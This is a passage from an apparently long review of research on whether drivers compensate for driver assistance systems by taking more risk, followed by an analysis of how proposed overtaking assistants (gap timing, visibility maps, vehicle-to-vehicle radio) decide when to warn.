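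The main weakness is that nobody could get hurt. People may be more willing to respond to a safety benefit by taking more risk when the worst outcome is a red dot on the screen, and a short drive between cones is not much like a daily commute. An earlier simulator study found no difference in speed between a group of drivers with guidance and a group without. Melman and colleagues suspected that the earlier study was not sensitive enough to detect a difference, since individual drivers vary so much.

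### Speeding tickets in Israel

Police records can show what drivers do on real roads, but they have another problem, which is that people choose their own cars. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched every speeding ticket that Israeli police issued in 2018 with the national vehicle register. The data covered 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models and 132,901 tickets, or about one ticket for every 20 cars.

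The researchers looked at three systems, which alert drivers when they leave their lane, get too close to the vehicle ahead or come near a pedestrian or cyclist. As the researchers describe them, none of these systems takes control of the car. Car models with these systems had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, the distance they travelled and the type of car (coefficients of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.13 in the statistical model).

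This does not show that the systems caused the speeding. Cars with the latest equipment tend to be newer and often more powerful, and people who like to drive fast may prefer them. The statistical model separated sports cars from family cars but did not control for engine power or for drivers' age or income. Cautious people may also seek out safety systems, which could hide some risk compensation by other drivers. Random assignment in the Munich study avoided both problems.

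Vertlib and colleagues tried to identify car models whose drivers were prone to breaking rules, using parking tickets as a sign of this. They found a link between safety systems and speeding only among those models. That is plausible, because someone who already wants to speed has the most to gain from feeling protected. But the researchers counted tickets per model, not per car, so a model with many tickets may just be popular. Because their data describe models, they also can't show whether any individual driver sped up after getting a warning system.

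### Do longer glances cancel the benefit?

Drivers can also respond to the added safety of driver assistance systems by looking away from the road more. Bärgman and Victor (2020), at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calculated whether this adds more risk than the systems remove in *Holistic assessment of driver assistance systems*.

They started with 34 real crashes in which American drivers ran into the vehicle ahead, all recorded by instruments in the drivers' own cars. They removed whatever the driver had done to avoid the crash and replayed it on a computer with a simulated driver, who was looking away as the danger developed, looked back, and began to brake half a second later. They ran 200 versions of each crash with glances of different lengths, which makes 6,800 simulations for each combination of system and driver behaviour.

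Twenty Volvo employees tuned a radio and picked songs while driving on a motorway near Gothenburg. Some of their glances away from the road were longer when they used adaptive cruise control, or a system that also steered, than when they drove unaided. Longer glances would, on their own, make a crash more likely.

But cars with these features also have a collision warning and automatic braking. When Bärgman and Victor added both to the simulation, the risk of a crash fell by more than 90%, far outweighing the effect of the longer glances. They then made the two systems fail silently at random. Even when the systems failed 90% of the time, the risk was lower than that of a driver tuning an old-fashioned radio in a car with no driver assistance, a benchmark that safety guidelines treat as acceptable.

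The calculation favours the technology in several ways. The simulated driver looks back at the road as soon as the warning sounds, whereas a real driver may react slowly or ignore it. The calculation covered only one kind of crash, so it would not have counted a driver who looked down and drifted into the oncoming lane. Unlike the Oslo taxi drivers, the simulated drivers did not speed up or follow more closely. Victor also worked for Volvo, although the researchers were open about presenting a method and not a precise estimate of risk.

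The benefit came from the warning and the braking, and adding adaptive cruise control or steering brought no significant further reduction. Automatic braking can make up for a careless glance because it acts when the driver does not. An overtaking assistant that only shows a symbol can't make up for a less careful check of the oncoming lane.

### What drivers say about themselves

Many newer cars can steer and control their speed at the same time, though the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The National Centre for Social Research reviewed 59 academic studies of these systems, all from 2017 or later, for the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). The Centre found that drivers often overestimated what the systems could do and were generally less attentive than when driving unaided. Those who trusted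 the systems too much paid less attention, reacted less well and sometimes used their phones.

Evidence on workload was mixed, with some studies finding drivers as engaged as in ordinary driving. The reviewers also called for studies that follow people over time, because behaviour may change as the novelty wears off. Most of their findings concern trust and attention, which only indirectly indicate whether people crash more.

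To study how people adapt in daily life, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone for an hour each. The drivers were 19 to 78 years old, and all owned cars with driver assistance. The drivers described losing driving skills, feeling more secure, paying less attention and getting used to warnings. One man said his wife could no longer reverse into a parking space as well when the garage lent them a car without a rear-view camera.

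Interviews like these can reveal why people change how they drive, for example because they trust the brakes to engage automatically, which speed measurements can't show. They are much less useful for estimating how common or dangerous a change is. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios recruited people through Facebook, online advertisements and email lists, and some of them had hardly used the systems in their cars. About three-quarters drove mainly in cities and only 3% mainly in the country, where an overtaking assistant would matter most.

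People also can't report what they haven't noticed. The driver in Summala's example, whose speed in curves creeps up over the months, would honestly tell an interviewer that nothing had changed. Another driver might blame a system for bad habits they had before buying the car.

### Automatic braking on real roads

Crash records avoid these difficulties because they reflect the result of everything drivers do, whether or not they are aware of it. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when a collision is imminent, has some of the best results. Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2026), in *Advances in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving technologies*, cite figures from PARTS, a US partnership between carmakers and the government. Cars with the system were involved in 46% fewer rear-end crashes if they were built from 2015 to 2017, and up to 52% fewer if they were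 built from 2021 to 2023.

These figures already include any compensation, so they limit how large it can have been. No system can prevent more than 100% of crashes, so if the actual reduction is 52%, f in Evans's formula can't be lower than -0.48, and compensation has cancelled at most about half of the benefit. The true share is probably smaller, since the brakes would have missed some crashes however people drove. Sekadakis and colleagues note, for example, that the brakes may work less well at night or in heavy rain.

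That limit applies only to rear-end crashes. If drivers look at their phones more because they trust the brakes, some may run off the road or drift into oncoming traffic instead, much as fatal crashes shifted from one type to another with anti-lock brakes. Cars with automatic braking may also have more careful owners. Still, a reduction of about half is large enough that a benefit would probably remain after allowing for such errors. There is also good reason to expect little compensation, because most drivers rarely feel the system work and it doesn't make ordinary journeys faster.

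## Do systems that only warn or inform change how much risk drivers take?

A warning, unlike automatic braking, helps only if the driver acts on it, and it usually concerns a driving error, such as following too closely or drifting over a line. This is a reason to expect less risk compensation than with better brakes. A buzzer that sounds because the car is too close to a truck does little to make the driver feel protected, and the quickest way to stop it is to drop back. Such a warning may work as feedback, like a driving instructor's remarks.

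An overtaking warning could also make things worse if drivers come to rely on it and stop watching the gap themselves. In *Safety Assessment of Driver Assistance Systems*, Carsten and Nilsson (2001) named over-reliance as a major concern with warnings. With systems that only inform, such as navigation, they worried more about distraction. They also argued that no theory can predict how drivers will respond to a particular system, so it has to be tested.

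### Following the vehicle ahead

Most trials of warnings measure headway, which is the time between the vehicle in front passing a point on the road and the driver's own car passing it. At 90 km/h, a headway of one second is 25 metres. (Following time, or how long a driver stays behind a slower vehicle, is something else.)

*Headway feedback improves intervehicular distance* (Shinar and Schechtman, 2002) describes a study of 43 drivers in Israel. For about three weeks, they drove with a device that only recorded their headway. For about three more weeks, the device also showed a red light at 1.2 seconds or less and sounded a buzzer at 0.8 seconds or less. The share of time drivers spent at 0.8 seconds or less fell from 20% to 15%, and the share above 1.2 seconds rose from 57% to 65%. The effect was similar for men and women, for younger and older drivers, and by day and by night.

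All 43 drivers worked for one of two high-technology firms, so they may not be typical. The silent weeks also came first for everyone, so any other change over the six weeks would look like an effect of the feedback. Still, the result is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

Later trials were less consistent. Zhu, Wang and Hu, in *Impact on car following behavior of a forward collision warning system*, compared their own trial in Shanghai with earlier ones:

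| Drivers | What the system did | Headway with the system on |
|---|---|---|
| 108 on a test drive | Showed a car icon that was green above 1.6 s, orange down to 1.1 s and red below that | 0.5 s longer |
| 30 on a test drive in Israel | Made a sound below 1 s | Longer |
| 43 Israelis in daily driving | Showed a red light at 1.2 s and sounded a buzzer at 0.8 s | Longer |
| 96 Americans in daily driving | Showed an icon that grew and turned from blue to yellow to red as the risk of a rear-end crash rose | Longer on freeways and by day |
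| American truck drivers | Made a sound at 3, 2 and 1 s | 0.28 s longer in dense traffic, 0.2 s longer with the wipers on |
| 108 Americans in daily driving | Warned of forward collisions and three other dangers | Slightly shorter |
| Drivers in a simulator | Displayed the headway and the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, with no warning sound | Shorter |
| 60 people in Shanghai in daily driving | Displayed the headway beside a car icon that stayed green down to 0.6 s, then turned red with a chime | 0.24 s shorter |

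(A European field trial also found longer headways, but those drivers were using adaptive cruise control along with the warning, and cruise control sets the headway itself. The cars in the 96-driver American trial had it too.)

The results may differ because the systems treated different behaviour as acceptable. A driver 0.7 seconds behind a truck would have heard a buzzer in the Israeli trial and seen a red icon in the first test drive. In Shanghai the same driver would have seen a green icon, which is easy to take as approval. The simulator display didn't indicate what was acceptable. The American trial with 108 drivers fits this explanation less well, because its system did warn drivers. Perhaps drivers treat a collision warning as a safety net, since it concerns an emergency and not their everyday habits. But this explanation came after the results, and with only eight trials it's easy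 to find a pattern that fits them.

A shorter headway is not always more dangerous. In Shanghai, the average headway shrank by about 4 metres at 60 km/h, but drivers spent no more time than before at headways below one second. They also reacted faster in some situations, such as when the gap was closing quickly. This is consistent with drivers judging gaps more accurately and so needing less room for error, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the system probably had not made driving less safe. The American result is harder to explain as harmless because, by their account, the share of time at headways below one second rose from 13% to 16%.

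In both trials, participants drove cars that the researchers had lent them, and the warnings were always off at first and on later. Part of the change may therefore have come from people following more closely once they were used to an unfamiliar car.

### Did drivers pay less attention?

The 108-driver American trial is also the best check on whether drivers offset a warning's benefit by doing other things at the wheel. For *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report*, Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues (2010) lent each participant a Honda Accord for about six weeks. The cars had cameras and warned of forward collisions, curves taken too fast, sideways drift and vehicles in the way of a lane change.

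Sayer and colleagues found no harmful change in how drivers divided their attention between driving and other activities. Nodine, Lam and colleagues concluded in a separate evaluation for the US government, *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* (2011), that the system had improved driving and safety overall. The warnings were off for the first 12 days and on for the next 28, which is long enough for a driver to notice that a system is reliable, but perhaps not long enough to form a habit of depending on it.

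Distracted drivers can still respond to warnings, even imperfect ones. *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers* describes an experiment in which 43 people drove a simulator while doing another task that needed their eyes and concentration. They dropped back in response to alarms, including those from a less reliable system.

### After the warnings stop

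If drivers learn from a warning's feedback, some of the benefit should remain after the warning is removed. Ben-Yaacov, Maltz and Shinar (2002), in *Effects of an in-vehicle collision avoidance warning system*, tested this with 30 drivers. Each drove 20 km with the warning silent, then 70 km with a sound whenever the headway fell below one second, then back with it silent. The system was set to make some errors. Six months later, the drivers returned and drove 20 km in the same car on the same route.

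At first, the drivers overestimated their headway, so many were closer to the vehicle ahead than they thought. After roughly 50 minutes of warnings, they kept longer headways, and they still did so half a year later. However, returning to the same car and road may have reminded them what the researchers were looking for, and a 20 km drive with a researcher's equipment on board is weak evidence of how they drove to work in the months between.

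Rewards seem to have less lasting effects. Merrikhpour (2013), in *Effects of a Feedback-Reward System on Speeding and Tailgating Behaviours*, analysed a Canadian trial that gave 37 drivers feedback and rewards for obeying speed limits and keeping a safe distance. In that trial and a similar Dutch one, drivers kept a safe distance for a larger share of the kilometres they drove while the system was running, but the improvement did not last after it stopped.

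Drivers who are paid to keep their distance have no reason to continue when the payments end, but drivers who have learned what a one-second gap looks like may remember it. An overtaking warning could teach drivers similarly by repeatedly showing them which stretches of road are too short for passing.

### Drifting out of the lane

Lane departure warnings gave the clearest improvement in the American trial. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Source References* page reports a 48% lower rate of lane departures for cars, with a similar trend for heavy trucks. Drivers also signalled more often before changing lanes.

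These results look like drivers responding to feedback. A warning that sounds as the wheels reach the line comes too late to prevent that departure, so much of the 48% reduction must come from steadier driving before any warning. Feedback would also explain the extra indicating, because lane departure systems usually stay silent when the driver has indicated, which makes indicating the easiest way to avoid the noise.

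The comparison is also fairer than the one based on Israeli speeding tickets, in which car models with this kind of warning had more tickets. People chose those cars themselves, while in the American comparison the same people drove with and without the warnings. But the American figure is for lane-keeping, not speed, so both findings could be true, since a driver can stay in the lane while speeding.

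### Crossing a stream of traffic

Drivers crossing a busy road must judge whether a gap in traffic is long enough, much as they do when overtaking. Engineers have built assistants for this task on opposite principles.

A US programme for rural junctions with stop signs produced an assistant designed to help drivers reject unsafe gaps in traffic. It indicates when it is unsafe to go, but never when it is safe. Becic and colleagues tested an in-car version in *Aging and the use of an in-vehicle intersection crossing assist system*, in which 32 older and younger people crossed a busy rural junction several times with and without it, in varying order. With the system on, they waited longer before crossing, and there was a trend towards accepting fewer small gaps, though the effects were modest. *Aging and the impact of distraction on an intersection crossing assist system* (Becic, Manser and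 colleagues, 2013) reported another experiment in which people again drove more cautiously with the system, and older drivers benefited more when they were distracted.

Dotzauer, de Waard and colleagues in Groningen (*Behavioral adaptation of young and older drivers*, 2014) tested an assistant that projected green, orange or red bars onto the windscreen of a driving simulator to show whether the next junction was safe to cross. They recruited 18 people aged 65 to 82 and 18 aged 20 to 25, and randomly gave the assistant to some in each age group. Everyone drove a 25 km city route eight times over two months.

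Drivers with the assistant went faster, stopped less often and spent less time crossing. They also made more critical crossings, in which a collision was only a short time away. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Intersection assistance* (2013), also found that older drivers crossed more quickly and made more critical crossings with assistance. According to the University of Groningen's *Driver assistance can help older drivers* (2015), the older drivers with the assistant also spent less time looking left and right.

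Drivers with the assistant still crashed less than those without it, even though their behaviour sounds like textbook risk compensation. In Evans's terms, f was negative but above -1, so their riskier driving cancelled only part of the safety benefit. A shorter margin does less harm when the display shows exactly where every other car is, as it can in a simulator. On a real street, a driver who has stopped looking left depends on sensors that may miss a motorcycle. Because crashes are rare and the groups were small, the difference in crashes is less certain than the changes in speed.

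### A gauge for hitting the gap

Tran Van, Berthelon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of assistance systems allowing older drivers to intercept moving inter-vehicular space*, gave drivers more precise help. Fourteen people with an average age of 73 and fourteen with an average age of 26 wore virtual reality headsets and approached a junction at about 58 km/h. A line of cars crossed from the left at 36 km/h, and the drivers had to pass through a 2.7-second gap in it without stopping. In some trials they would reach the middle of the gap if they held their speed, and in others they had to speed up or slow down.

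One aid was a dashboard gauge with a cursor showing where in the gap the driver would cross at the current speed. The other put the cursor in the traffic scene.

Drivers crossed an average of 0.27 seconds ahead of the middle of the gap without help, 0.15 seconds ahead with the gauge and 0.20 seconds ahead with the cursor in the scene. Tran Van and colleagues treated the shift toward the middle as a slightly smaller safety margin. They suggested risk homeostasis as the reason, meaning that drivers who can see exactly where they will cross feel less risk and so no longer aim for the front of the gap.

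Whether the margin shrank depends on which car matters more. Half the gap is 1.35 seconds, so drivers without help crossed about 1.6 seconds ahead of the car behind the gap and 1.1 seconds behind the car in front of it. With the gauge, these margins were 1.5 and 1.2 seconds, so the smaller one grew. But aiming for the front of the gap makes sense, because the car in front is already moving out of the way while the car behind is heading towards the driver. Drivers with the gauge therefore gave up a little protection. They gave up more when they had to speed up to catch the gap, and then tended to cross in its second half.

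The aids also made driving more consistent from one attempt to the next. This reduces the number of very poor crossings, which may well matter more than a tenth of a second's difference in the average. More worryingly, eye tracking showed that older drivers looked at the dashboard gauge 62% of the time, compared with 36% for younger drivers. Putting the cursor in the scene avoided this because drivers needed to look there anyway.

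### Seeing through fog

Vision enhancement systems use an infrared camera to show the driver a clearer image of the road in fog or darkness. Carsten and Nilsson put them in a separate category because they inform the driver continuously and change the basic relationship between the driver and the road. In *Behavioural Compensation by Drivers of a Simulator*, Stanton and Pinto (2000) tested a simulated system that laid a red image over the road ahead, using eleven students whose average age was 21.

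Each student drove for ten minutes in each of six conditions, always in the same order: by day, at night, at night with the system, in fog, in fog with the system, and in fog after the system had failed. Visibility in the fog was 50 metres. Students drove significantly faster with the system than without it, both at night and in fog. They also overtook more with the system in fog, but it made little difference to overtaking at night.

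During the last drive, the display turned white, but it worked normally after the students switched it off and on again. The failure still shook their trust, and they drove much more slowly, at about the speed they had chosen in fog without any help.

The speeds alone can't establish Stanton and Pinto's conclusion that drivers had brought their risk back to its previous level. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop within 50 metres from about 65 km/h. If the system doubled the visible distance, the same driver could stop in time from about 100 km/h. Some of the extra speed may therefore have been reasonable, and the experiment did not measure how much room drivers had to spare. The fixed order is another problem, because people also speed up as they get used to a simulator. However, the drop in speed after the failure shows that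 practice was not the only influence.

Better visibility alone can have a similar effect. Stanton and Pinto cite a field study by Ward and Wilde, who compared two railway crossings. Drivers approached faster at the crossing where they had a clearer view of oncoming trains, and there was no net gain in safety.

Stanton and Pinto proposed shortening the distance shown on the display whenever a driver went too fast. This is the same idea as the steering guidance that fades out above 125 km/h.

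### "Do not" and "you can"

Drivers generally became more careful when a system warned them about something they were doing. They kept longer headways in most trials with headway warnings, drifted out of their lanes less and waited longer at the rural junction. When a system made a difficult task easier, as with the coloured bars in Groningen and the infrared image in fog, they used the help to go faster or cut their margins. This fits the idea that drivers compensate when they have something to gain. A message that they can proceed saves them time and some of the work of checking, while a warning against proceeding only delays them.

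The evidence for this distinction is not clear-cut. Much of the support for "do not" warnings comes from real roads, while researchers tested the "you can" systems in simulators, where drivers may be bolder. The headway results from Shanghai and from the 108 American drivers also show that a system with warnings can lead people to follow more closely.

Many systems both warn drivers and signal permission, intentionally or not. The Groningen bars were sometimes red, and the absence of a warning can look like permission. The American stop-sign assistant, like Bauske and Fleig's prototype, gave only warnings, and drivers did not become bolder when it gave none. This is encouraging, but the assistant monitored crossing traffic, so unlike the prototype's blank display, the absence of a warning gave drivers some information about approaching cars.

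## How does an overtaking assistant decide when to warn?

An overtaking assistant has to work out whether the driver could get past before an oncoming car arrives. Engineers have proposed doing this by timing the gap to the next oncoming car, by comparing the length of road the driver can see with the length the manoeuvre needs, or by using radio messages that cars send each other. These designs differ most in what information the system has about the oncoming car, and therefore in what a driver can conclude when there is no warning.

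### Timing the gap

Hegeman and colleagues sketched the most direct design, which measures the driver's own speed, the oncoming car's speed and the distance between the two cars, then calculates how long they will take to meet. If both are travelling at 90 km/h, the gap closes at 50 metres a second, so cars 600 metres apart will meet in 12 seconds.

The system compares this time with a threshold, the average time that overtaking takes plus a margin. With the Dutch average of 7.8 seconds and a margin of 3 seconds, the threshold is about 11 seconds, or 550 metres at these speeds. Hegeman and colleagues preferred a margin of four seconds for the decision to pull out. They suggested three seconds as the point at which the system should warn of a vehicle closing in during the manoeuvre.

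Many drivers take longer than the average. Hegeman and colleagues give the standard deviation of overtaking times as 2.5 seconds in one place and 1.9 in another. If the times follow a bell curve, about 6 to 12% of manoeuvres would take longer than the whole 10.8-second gap. With a four-second margin, the figure would be 2 to 5%. These are probably overestimates, because most of the drivers they filmed could see no oncoming car when they pulled out and had no need to hurry. But the threshold would be too short for some roads. On the mountain road in Yunnan, where overtaking took 10.2 seconds on average, an 11-second gap would leave the typical driver less than a second to spare.

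A calculation that assumes constant speeds also overestimates the gap, because the overtaking car speeds up. Suppose a driver doing 80 km/h pulls out when an oncoming car doing 90 is 11 seconds away at those speeds. If the driver accelerates to 105 km/h and averages 100 over the 7.8 seconds it takes to overtake, the cars are only about 2 seconds apart at the end, not the 3 seconds the calculation gives.

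Hegeman and colleagues wanted the system to check the gap and also use satellite navigation to find bends, junctions and overtaking bans. It would keep checking for oncoming cars until the driver was back in lane. It would also announce gaps before they opened, since drivers tend to decide that early. Bauske and Fleig describe a later version by Hegeman's group, with a small traffic light beside the rear-view mirror that shows green or red and blinks for three seconds before it changes. Blinking before the light turns red could tempt drivers to hurry, as the blinking green at Israeli junctions seems to have done.

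This design signals when a driver can overtake as well as when not to, so it has to detect oncoming traffic accurately. No sensor had enough range for this when Hegeman and colleagues wrote. PReVENT, a European project at the time, aimed to detect vehicles approaching at a relative speed of 120 km/h, but two cars each travelling at 90 km/h approach each other at 180 km/h.

Today's best sensors reach 250 metres, which is still too short. Two oncoming cars, each travelling at 90 km/h, cover that distance in 5 seconds, so a car that is out of range when the driver pulls out can arrive before an average manoeuvre is over. A system with these sensors could warn the driver about an oncoming car it detects, but it could never safely indicate that the road is clear for overtaking.

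### Comparing the view with the distance needed

Bauske and Fleig avoided the problem by building a prototype that doesn't detect oncoming cars. It always assumes that one is about to appear at the furthest point the driver can see, and checks only whether the driver would have time to finish overtaking.

Whenever there is a vehicle ahead within sensor range, the prototype goes through these steps once a second:

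1. It predicts where the driver's car would draw level with the other vehicle if the driver pulled out now. This is the point of no return.
2. It calculates how much clear road the driver would need from there.
3. It looks up how far the driver could see from there.
4. It shows the warning symbol if the driver would see less road than they need, or if there is a junction within the distance needed.

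The visibility figures come from a 3D map that includes hills and trees. Every 10 metres along the road, a computer draws a straight line from a driver's eye, one metre above the road, to a spot 10 metres ahead in the opposite lane. If nothing blocks the line, it tries 20 metres, then 30, until something does.

The symbol also appears if the driver would have no room to pull back in. At 80 km/h, a car 4.5 metres long needs a gap of about 49 metres between the vehicle it is passing and the next one to leave one second's distance at each end.

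For the second step, Bauske and Fleig use this formula:

required distance = remaining distance to travel + margin + distance the oncoming car covers

- The **remaining distance to travel** is how far the overtaking car goes from the point of no return until it can pull back in. It has to gain half the length of each vehicle, plus the distance the slower vehicle covers in one second, while the slower vehicle keeps moving.
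- The **margin** is the distance that would still separate the overtaking car from the oncoming one. Bauske and Fleig set it at 1.5 seconds, multiplied by the sum of the two cars' speeds at that moment.
- The **distance the oncoming car covers** is its assumed speed multiplied by the time the overtaking car needs to finish.

The assumed speed of an oncoming car is deliberately high. Bauske and Fleig set it by fitting a line to the upper end of the speeds found in studies of how fast people drive under different speed limits. On a road with a 100 km/h limit, the prototype uses 124 km/h.

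### A worked example

Suppose a car doing 105 km/h is passing one doing 80, and both are 4.5 metres long. At 80 km/h a car covers 22.2 metres in a second, so from the point of no return the faster car still has to gain 4.5 + 22.2 = 26.7 metres. It is 25 km/h faster, so it gains 6.9 metres a second and needs 3.8 seconds.

In that time it travels 112 metres, and an oncoming car doing 124 km/h covers 133 metres. A margin of 1.5 seconds at their combined speed of 63.6 metres a second adds 95 metres. The driver therefore needs to see about 340 metres of clear road.

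Bauske and Fleig give about 400 metres for their own scenario with the same two speeds. A longer vehicle could explain the difference, since the formula gives 402 metres if the slower vehicle is an 18-metre truck.

The margin leaves some room for an even faster oncoming car. If that car were doing 150 km/h, the overtaking car would return to its lane with just under one second left instead of 1.5.

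The 340 metres apply only from the point of no return. To be sure of finishing from the moment of pulling out, the driver would need to see about 670 metres ahead. With the acceleration that the prototype assumes, drawing level from one second behind takes another 5.3 seconds, during which the overtaking and oncoming cars come 327 metres closer together.

A blank display means that there will be enough road in view when the two vehicles are level, provided the driver looks again then and is ready to give up. The driver may not be able to see enough road at the start to complete the whole manoeuvre. A driver who decides at the start and then watches only the truck can meet a car that was out of sight at first. Hegeman and colleagues filmed nobody dropping back, so drivers may not be in the habit of reconsidering during the first few seconds.

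The map also does not show fog or a tall truck directly ahead that blocks the driver's view. Where the map is missing or too coarse, the system has to tell the driver that it is unavailable. Otherwise the driver could not tell whether a blank display meant no warning or no data. Bauske and Fleig tested a coarser visibility calculation. With test points 60 metres apart instead of 10, the warning would mostly have lasted slightly longer, but in a few places it would have gone out briefly in the middle of a stretch where it should have stayed on.

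### When the driver speeds

The prototype assumes that drivers overtake at no more than 5% above the speed limit, and never above 105 km/h, using 80% of the available acceleration. In Bauske and Fleig's simulator, people reached 128 km/h on average while overtaking and often pressed the accelerator to the floor.

At a steady 128 km/h, the same formula gives a much shorter distance:

| | Overtaking at 105 km/h | Overtaking at 128 km/h |
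|---|---|---|
| Time from level to back in lane | 3.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Remaining distance to travel | 112 m | 71 m |
| Margin | 95 m | 105 m |
| Distance the oncoming car covers | 133 m | 69 m |
| Required distance | 340 m | 245 m |

The faster driver needs 95 metres less because they gain on the slower car almost twice as quickly and spend less time in the oncoming lane. Speeding still doesn't make overtaking safe, because a car at 128 km/h carries about 50% more energy into a crash than it would at 105 km/h and is harder to control when pulling back in.

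A speeding driver also reaches the point of no return sooner than the system predicts. In the example, the prototype predicts that the driver will draw level 144 metres after pulling out. But people in the simulator typically started half a second behind the other vehicle, not one second. A driver who does that and uses full acceleration draws level after only 87 metres, so the prototype has checked the view from a point 57 metres further on. If the road is just opening up after a bend, the driver may commit while the bend still hides the stretch that the system assumed would be visible.

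When Bauske and Fleig recalculated the predictions assuming full acceleration and no speed ceiling, the error almost disappeared. But they were reluctant to build a system that plans for drivers to break the law. The symbol would also go out too early for drivers who obey the law. It would go out when 245 metres were in view, but a driver who kept to 105 km/h would need 340.

They suggest predicting several points of no return, including ones that only a speeding driver would reach, and leaving the display blank only if the view is long enough at all of them. That would protect both kinds of driver, but people who drive within the limit would get more warnings and might come to see the system as fussy.

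### Messages between cars

The system would not have to detect the oncoming car with its own sensors if that car broadcast its position. In this design, every car sends out its position, speed and acceleration by radio several times a second. The driver's car uses these messages to predict where all the vehicles will be and warns the driver if passing would end in a collision.

American transport planners call this a Do Not Pass Warning. According to CVRIA's *Do Not Pass Warning*, an entry in a US catalogue of uses for such radios, the system warns a driver who tries to pass when oncoming vehicles occupy the stretch of road needed to do so. It also alerts a driver who is only following a slower vehicle that this stretch is occupied.

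Motro, Chu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested how well such a system would detect danger (*Vehicular Ad-Hoc Network Simulations of Overtaking Maneuvers on Two-Lane Rural Highways*). They simulated 2,000 overtaking situations, with starting speeds of mostly 55 to 90 mph (89 to 145 km/h), and ran each one with nine different radio settings, for a total of 18,000 manoeuvres. Each car sent a message every tenth of a second. The system had to warn the driver before they pulled out, which happened 1 to 4 seconds after they decided to overtake.

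Motro and colleagues deliberately made most of the situations dangerous so that they would have enough collisions to study. They counted 14,121 collisions, including any case in which the cars were less than one second from hitting each other when the overtaking car was ready to pull back in. The simulated drivers ignored all warnings, so the results show how well the system detects danger but not how people would respond to the warnings.

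The system detected 67% of the collisions in time. In 98.5% of the cases it missed, the overtaking car had received nothing from the oncoming one, nearly always because that car was still out of range. Range made an enormous difference when the radios and sensors otherwise worked perfectly:

| Approximate radio range | Collisions missed |
|---|---|
| 430 m | 78% |
| 600 m | 27% |
| 860 m | 1% |

Two cars approaching each other, each doing 70 mph, close the gap at about 63 metres a second. Safe manoeuvres in the simulation took an average of 9 seconds, during which the gap would shrink by more than 560 metres, before adding any margin. Motro and colleagues concluded that the radios would need a range of roughly 900 metres to catch nearly every unsafe manoeuvre. The usual class of device reaches 600 metres at maximum power, and reaching 860 metres took twice that power.

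Lost messages mattered far less. Even when the simulation dropped three-quarters of them, the share of missed collisions rose by less than five percentage points. If a driver takes 2.5 seconds to pull out, an oncoming car in range sends about 25 messages in that time, and the chance of losing all 25 at that loss rate is less than 1 in 1,000.

The dependence on range is convincing because it follows from the geometry, but the exact percentages are less convincing. The 67% is an average over the nine settings, seven of which used the 600-metre range, and a shorter range would be enough at the lower speeds of many European country roads. On the other hand, the simulated signals faded almost as slowly as they would in empty space, and real hills and woods could shorten the range exactly where drivers can't see what is coming.

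A radio-based assistant can't detect a car that has no radio, which the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Do Not Pass Warning (DNPW)* lists as the drawback of the design. If half of all cars had the radio, a driver would get no warning about the other half, whatever the range. When no warning came, the road could be empty, or there could be a car just out of range or one without a radio 300 metres away.

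### What drivers can buy

As of 2026, no overtaking assistant for two-lane roads appears to be on sale. The closest products are emergency aids. The *Driver assistance guide* for Kia's EV9 describes a function that helps steer the car away from an oncoming vehicle during a lane change. The function acts when there is a risk of collision and does not advise the driver whether to pull out.

Volvo has a similar function for drivers who drift towards oncoming traffic at 60 to 140 km/h. According to Volvo Cars' *Assistance during collision risks in oncoming traffic*, it does not steer if the driver is using the turn signal or actively operating the car, so it does not help with a deliberate overtake. Volvo also says the warnings "always come very late".

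The message-based design that Motro and colleagues simulated uses a radio standard called DSRC, which is being phased out in the United States. The US communications regulator, the FCC, had set aside frequencies for DSRC, but twenty years later the planned services "had not come to fruition", according to the Federal Register's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024). DSRC must stop operating by 14 December 2026, and the FCC is moving to C-V2X, a newer standard that grew out of mobile-phone technology. C-V2X radios may have a different range, but they too will only detect cars that carry one.

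Bauske and Fleig's design needs neither new sensors nor radios in other cars, which makes it the easiest to sell. It also has the least information about the road at the moment of overtaking.

### How much margin is enough?

The warning threshold in each of these systems depends on physics and on someone's decision about how close a pass may come to a collision and still count as safe. Motro and colleagues set this margin at one second, Bauske and Fleig at 1.5, and Hegeman and colleagues at about four. In the worked example at 105 km/h, a one-second margin would require 308 metres of clear road and a four-second margin 499. With 400 metres in view, the display would therefore stay blank under a one-second margin and light the symbol under a four-second margin.

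The choice also determines which warnings count as mistakes. Motro and colleagues' system gave unnecessary warnings in fewer than 4% of the safe manoeuvres, and most of the manoeuvres with these warnings ended with less than two seconds to spare. A driver who wants a margin of at least two seconds would consider those warnings correct.

A longer margin isn't necessarily safer, because it keeps the symbol lit on more stretches where drivers can see that they could pass, and they may learn to ignore it. A shorter margin gives drivers more reason to believe the symbol but leaves them less room for a mistake when the display is blank.

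Hegeman and colleagues wanted drivers to be able to adjust the threshold within fixed limits, as they can with the following distance in adaptive cruise control. Bauske and Fleig likewise suggest letting drivers choose a margin between 1.5 and 2 seconds. This might reduce unwanted warnings, but people in a hurry would probably choose the shortest setting, and the drivers who most need a long margin may be the least likely to choose one.

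## Is waiting longer to overtake a measure of safety?

An overtaking assistant with a long margin keeps its warning symbol lit on more of the road, so drivers who heed it spend more time behind slower vehicles. Researchers can measure this following time easily, but crashes are much harder to study because they are so rare. Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, cite an estimate of thousands of traffic conflicts, or near misses, for every crash. Studies of overtaking therefore rely on several surrogate safety measures, including following time, in place of crash counts.

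### Two readings of the same wait

Hegeman, Tapani and Hoogendoorn (2009) simulated traffic with an overtaking assistant and counted time spent following as lost comfort. A driver who wants to do 90 km/h but is stuck behind a truck at 70 would probably agree. Bauske and Fleig, however, predicted that drivers would follow for longer with their assistant, and when drivers did, they took this as a sign of more patient and therefore safer driving.

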